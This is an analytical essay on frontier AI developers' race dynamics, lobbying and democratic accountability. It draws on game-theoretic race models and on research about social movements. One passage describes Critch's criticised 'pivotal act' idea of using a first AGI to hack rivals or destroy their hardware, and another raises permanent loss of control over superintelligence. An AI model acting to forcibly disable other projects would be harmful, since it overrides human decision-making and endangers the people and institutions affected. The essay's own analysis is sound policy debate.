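Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

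In public statements, the companies accept part of the criticism. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks, and asks Congress to replace this arrangement with mandatory national requirements and democratically accountable standards. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how AI is used and that slowing down would leave more time for public debate, but neither he nor Lehane offers to stop until the public has decided.

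The companies could also answer that the public already has a say through elected governments, which can regulate AI. Bessent, who belongs to such a government, opposes a pause. This reply is somewhat convincing in the United States, but people in other countries cannot vote there. It is also less convincing if the companies use their influence to weaken laws that elected representatives propose.

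AI developers have a mixed record of matching their methods to their stated aims. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, said in September that technology companies often say one thing in public while their lobbyists do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. That same month, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had supported the Massachusetts audits. He also endorsed four California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of AI's recent jump in capabilities.

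Anthropic faced a similar accusation in October, when Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill under discussion. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

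Companies often draft legislation and share it privately, and Anthropic was at least asking for a federal law that would bind the company itself. But Anthropic's draft set a high bar for stopping a dangerous model, and the public saw it only because someone leaked it. In November Amodei published an outline of the legislation he wanted, which included limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

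## Does the evidence from movements apply to AI developers?

The gap between the companies' methods and their promises affects results only if methods shape outcomes in a company as they may in a movement. Few people have argued in print that they do, and nobody seems to have tested it.

The closest published argument is *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He criticises the idea that the first team to build a safe AGI should use it to forcibly shut down every other AGI project, for example by hacking competitors or destroying their hardware. He thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A team that expects to attack its competitors has to hire people who can tolerate that, finds it hard to work with outsiders and comes to distrust its own newer staff. Rivals who learn of the plan become afraid and take more risks to finish first. Critch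 accepts that humanity may need a way to shut down runaway AI, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan it. He added that the leading laboratories did not seem to hold the philosophy he was criticising.

Goldman made a similar argument about coercion, but Critch offers predictions rather than cases and does not draw on the history of movements. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center argues that people make democratic values real by practising them, and applies this to AI. A researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) about what past movements could teach a future movement for AI safety, but that question concerns the companies' critics rather than the companies. None of these writers asks whether the findings on campaigns, and on the regimes that follow them, apply to companies. Any answer, including the one below, is therefore an argument from analogy.

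### Which mechanisms have a counterpart in a company?

Unarmed campaigns are thought to win because large numbers of people can withdraw their cooperation. An AI company's customers can also leave, but most would go to a rival. Its employees have more power, because skilled researchers are scarce. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within five days. So a company's staff can overrule its board. But OpenAI's employees used this power to restore a chief executive, and many owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

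Advocates of AI safety have mostly worked without a mass following, and this may have hurt their cause. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes their early successes with governments as fragile. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the European Union prepared to weaken and delay its AI Act. But new governments also reverse popular policies. Some advocates have since changed their approach. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Research on campaigns applies much more directly to Team Human than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

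A company has no real counterpart to a coalition too broad for one member to dominate, because one chief executive is in charge even though investors, staff and directors may disagree. The nearest equivalent would be an agreement among developers and governments that no single party could change. Such an agreement has some support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of several rival companies backed him. More than 1,300 computer scientists also asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for it. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the companies already in the lead. This worry is reasonable, because a coalition of competitors is much less varied than one of unions, churches and students.

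Habit has a more obvious counterpart among AI developers. A developer that spends ten years releasing products ahead of its rivals, guarding its results and deciding for itself which risks are acceptable may go on doing so after it has won. But in movements, the effects of habit were hard to separate from those of surviving organisations and unchanged circumstances, and an experiment on AI races suggests that circumstances matter a good deal. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the experiment's game, describes two players who repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. Unsafe choices bring a higher payoff in each round but add to the risk of a setback, which can strike only the winner. The original experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), found that players became less careful when they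 were losing.

If the same is true of companies, a careless developer might become careful once it had a secure lead. This would count against Goldman's view that people keep using a method after the emergency that justified it has ended. However, the players risked only their own winnings, so the game cannot show how people behave when a setback would harm everyone else.

The closest analogy is with movements that later governed. Like a victorious guerrilla army, a company that built the first superintelligence would presumably keep it, along with the computers it runs on and the staff who understand it. The Jura anarchists' question about authoritarian organisations would then apply to the company's own rules. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have tried to limit their owners' control. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the board of its business, and in 2023 Anthropic set up a trust,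 whose members hold no shares, to choose some of its directors. But the public elects neither body, and neither company appears to have set a condition for handing its most important decisions to a public authority. A government might also seize the technology, in which case the state's habits would matter more than the company's.

### Differences that weaken the comparison

The movements in the datasets challenged governments, usually with little money. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026, and the American government wants the company and its rivals to keep going. Such a company does not need volunteers or soldiers who refuse to shoot, so the findings about how campaigns win are of almost no use in predicting which developer will succeed. The research on worker cooperatives is more applicable because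 cooperatives are firms and have to keep their principles while competing in a market.

Safety and democracy also depend on methods in different ways. Dictatorial and democratic organizations can each produce a sound bridge or one that collapses. Similarly, there is no general reason to expect aggressive business methods to give an AI system aggressive aims. Racing threatens safety for more ordinary reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time to work on alignment, draw money away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. These effects are likely but not inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that legal liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can encourage competitors to prioritize safety.

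Democratic control is different because the process is part of the outcome. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025) that a small group of researchers cannot decide for everyone what a well-behaved AI is. Her example is from 2024, when fraudulent AI-generated adverts were spreading in Taiwan. The government texted 200,000 people at random, and 447 citizens who reflected the make-up of the population discussed what to do in groups of ten. Parliament passed new laws within months, and Tang reports that the adverts had gone by 2025. The case shows that ordinary people can help make rules about AI quickly. It is weaker evidence on whether they could decide how fast to train a new model, because that requires knowledge that the companies keep to themselves.

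In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. Häggström (2025) notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that giving everyone on Earth the same right over new technology would prohibit almost any large project, while any weaker right would leave some people exposed to a risk they refused. He concludes that developers instead need collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That condition would be hard to meet even in one country, and AI developers put people in every country at risk.

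The last difference is that an AI catastrophe might be permanent. Tanzania's one-party state allowed opposition parties again in 1992, and many other countries have lost democracy and recovered it. Researchers who study movements can therefore treat a failure as one episode in a longer history. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they might never be able to put things right.

Repeated small risks are also more dangerous when failure is permanent. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's statement that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction to continue developing AI. Aaronson meant the total risk. If companies instead accepted a 2% risk for each new model, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49%.

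### The case for racing

The best argument for racing also depends on permanence. If a careless developer could cause an irreversible disaster, a careful one has more reason to build advanced AI first. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its decision to compete "a calculated bet".

A developer with excellent principles but a weak model may have no influence when it matters most. Movement research offers some support for this by analogy, because counterrevolutions succeeded much less often against revolutionary governments that had their own armed forces. As one reader replied to Critch, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," and people who ask a developer not to build stronger models also have to explain who will restrain the other developers.

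An army can defeat returning exiles, but a company with the best model cannot prevent a rival from training a better one. To get comparable protection, the company would have to use its AI to disable the rival, which is the plan Critch warns against, or persuade governments to restrain everyone. Critch prefers persuasion and suggests that companies show influential outsiders what their systems can do before those systems become uncontrollable. Venezuela's leaders similarly relied on a large coalition in 1958. Critch's critics doubt that governments would respond in time, and the White House accord that the companies' warnings had helped to produce by September 2026 gives them some support. Basu summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

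The analogy also leaves out how rivals react. A deposed ruler wants to return however fast the revolutionaries move, but an AI company may speed up because a competitor has. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point central to its case and also argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning. Even a secure victory would settle only who holds power, as the long-lived revolutionary dictatorships show.

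### What models of AI races predict

Economists and philosophers have used game theory to study how competition affects safety. In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

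A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is *ε* of extra risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

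*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*e* × *n*), or zero if *μ* is at least *e* × *n*. The table shows the risk when *μ* is 1.

| Number of teams | Risk with full enmity (*e* = 1) | Risk with half as much enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

These percentages show that hostility and extra competitors can make sensible teams take enormous risks, but they are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of *μ* and *e*. More surprisingly, information can also raise the risk. With two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know their own skill, and it stays there if they also know each other's.

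This result is an argument against openness only if companies choose their level of safety once. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any time, while the safe level of capability rises steadily as safety research advances. If either firm exceeds that level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a slower pace even if they care only about profit. In between, either outcome can persist. Hidden progress makes a slow pace harder to maintain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could therefore help firms keep to a slower pace.

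In that middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and a firm's conduct can shape those expectations. A company's record of keeping or breaking its promises to slow down may therefore determine whether mutual restraint is possible. This is the closest the formal models come to the claim that means shape ends, but the link between a company's record and its rivals' expectations is an inference that the paper does not test.

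*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, a catastrophe harms every firm equally, whoever wins, so its size cancels out when a firm compares moving first with moving second. Only the prize affects the choice, and firms may race even when they expect to lose money. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a different result because the leading firm can reduce the danger by pausing. Whether fear restrains companies therefore depends partly on whether one of them can reduce the danger by stopping.

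A more realistic model suggests that a single company can make only a modest difference. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates the period between an AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months. If all three followed a common rule on how much computing power goes into making models more capable, it would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4%. If only one laboratory follows the rule, its rivals partly slow down and the risk falls much less.

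The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The benefit of delay also depends on safety research continuing to produce useful results during the extra months. Gan's results about incentives depend less on the exact numbers. The White House accord sets no speed limit, so in the model each company still gains as much from speeding up as before.

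In all these models, the danger comes from the situation companies are in rather than their character. In them, sincere people can race to disaster, and one company's good conduct does little unless it changes what the others do. The models therefore give more support to shared, enforceable rules than to the idea that a virtuous developer will produce a virtuous AI.

### When would a careful entrant reduce the risk?

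A developer that joins a race to make it safer might win and behave better than the others would have, and its presence might make the others more or less careful. An example with invented numbers shows how these two effects combine.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful developer stays out. If it enters, it has a one in four chance of winning, and its AI would carry a risk of 10%. Call the risk when a rival wins *r*. Entry lowers the total risk only if:

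(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × *r*) < 20%

This gives *r* < 23.3%. If competition with the newcomer raises the rivals' risk from 20% to 22%, the total falls to 19% and entry helps a little. If it raises their risk to 26%, the total is 22% and entry makes things worse, even though the newcomer is half as risky as the others were before it arrived. Imitation could also make the rivals safer. If their risk fell to 18%, the total would be 16%, the result Amodei hopes for from a "Race to the Top".

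The margin is sensitive to how good the newcomer really is.

| Entrant's chance of winning | Risk if the entrant wins | Entry helps if rivals' risk stays below |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 23.3% |
| 25% | 15% | 21.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 21.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% |

It is hard for a founder to judge these numbers. According to Häggström, OpenAI was founded partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each new group of founders had reason to think it would be more careful than the last, and each added a competitor. People who overrate their own caution are also more likely to start a company because they think it will be safer, so the average new company is probably less safe than its founders believe.

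The calculation is different for a company that has already entered. Its discoveries may have spread and its rivals may have sped up, so leaving might not return the risk to 20%. Staying could therefore be right even if entering was wrong. Even if entry did cut the risk from 20% to 16%, the people exposed to the remaining risk would not have agreed to it, so the calculation is relevant to the companies' promise of safety but not to their promise of democracy.

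### Testing a developer's consistency

If a failure could be permanent, the public has to judge a developer's methods by what it can observe before the outcome is known. The research suggests six tests, some much better supported than others.

| Test | Question to ask | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments | Does weakening a safety promise require an outsider's consent? | Evidence from cooperatives and city budgets, applied by analogy |
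| Outside veto | Can someone the company neither pays nor appoints stop a training run? | Evidence on independent groups in new democracies, applied by analogy |
| Conditions for stopping | Did the company say in advance what would make it stop, and did it then stop? | Mainly race models |
| Effect on rivals | Do competitors become safer or just faster in response? | Race models, but direct evidence is possible |
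| Public decisions | Has the company obeyed a costly public decision it disagreed with? | What "democratic" means |
| Handover | Is there a date or condition for giving up control? | Analogy with a few revolutions |

The evidence is strongest for the first test. French cooperatives kept their principles when the law made it unprofitable to abandon them, while Porto Alegre's budget assemblies depended on the goodwill of whoever was mayor. A safety policy that a company can rewrite alone resembles the assemblies more than the cooperatives. A policy that nobody could change would also be dangerous, because early ideas about AI risk may be wrong. Requiring a regulator or court to approve changes would allow the policy to be revised in light of new evidence without leaving the decision to the company that gains from the change.

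The evidence for an outside veto is more indirect. Democracies seemed to last longer where unions, courts and associations could oppose their own side's leaders. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI cannot halt a training run. In June 2026, Amodei proposed a law on testing frontier models, which could create a veto if it let a regulator block an unsafe system. The regulator would still need expertise and protection from industry influence, since a captured regulator would give companies' decisions undeserved legitimacy.

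A company can easily word its conditions for stopping so that it can never break them. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted leading developers and governments to be able to slow or pause AI development together. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic made such a slowdown conditional on agreement among its global peers and a means of enforcement. In Gan's model, stopping alone achieves much less, so the company has a fair excuse for waiting. But if every developer waits for the others, nobody ever has to stop. A better test is whether a company legally commits to joining a common rule once named rivals do, and accepts some delay of its own in the meantime.

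Researchers could improve the test of effects on rivals most quickly. They could record when each company releases a model or adopts a safeguard, and check whether competitors then shorten their testing or copy the safeguard. Because there are few leading developers and they all respond to the same news, the results would be rough, but still better than a founder's guess about whether *r* is above or below 23.3%.

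The remaining two tests concern power more than safety. José Figueres's handover of power in Costa Rica is encouraging, but one victorious rebel's example is weak evidence about what a company would do. The test of whether a company obeys public decisions doesn't depend on such evidence, because obeying them is part of what democratic control means.
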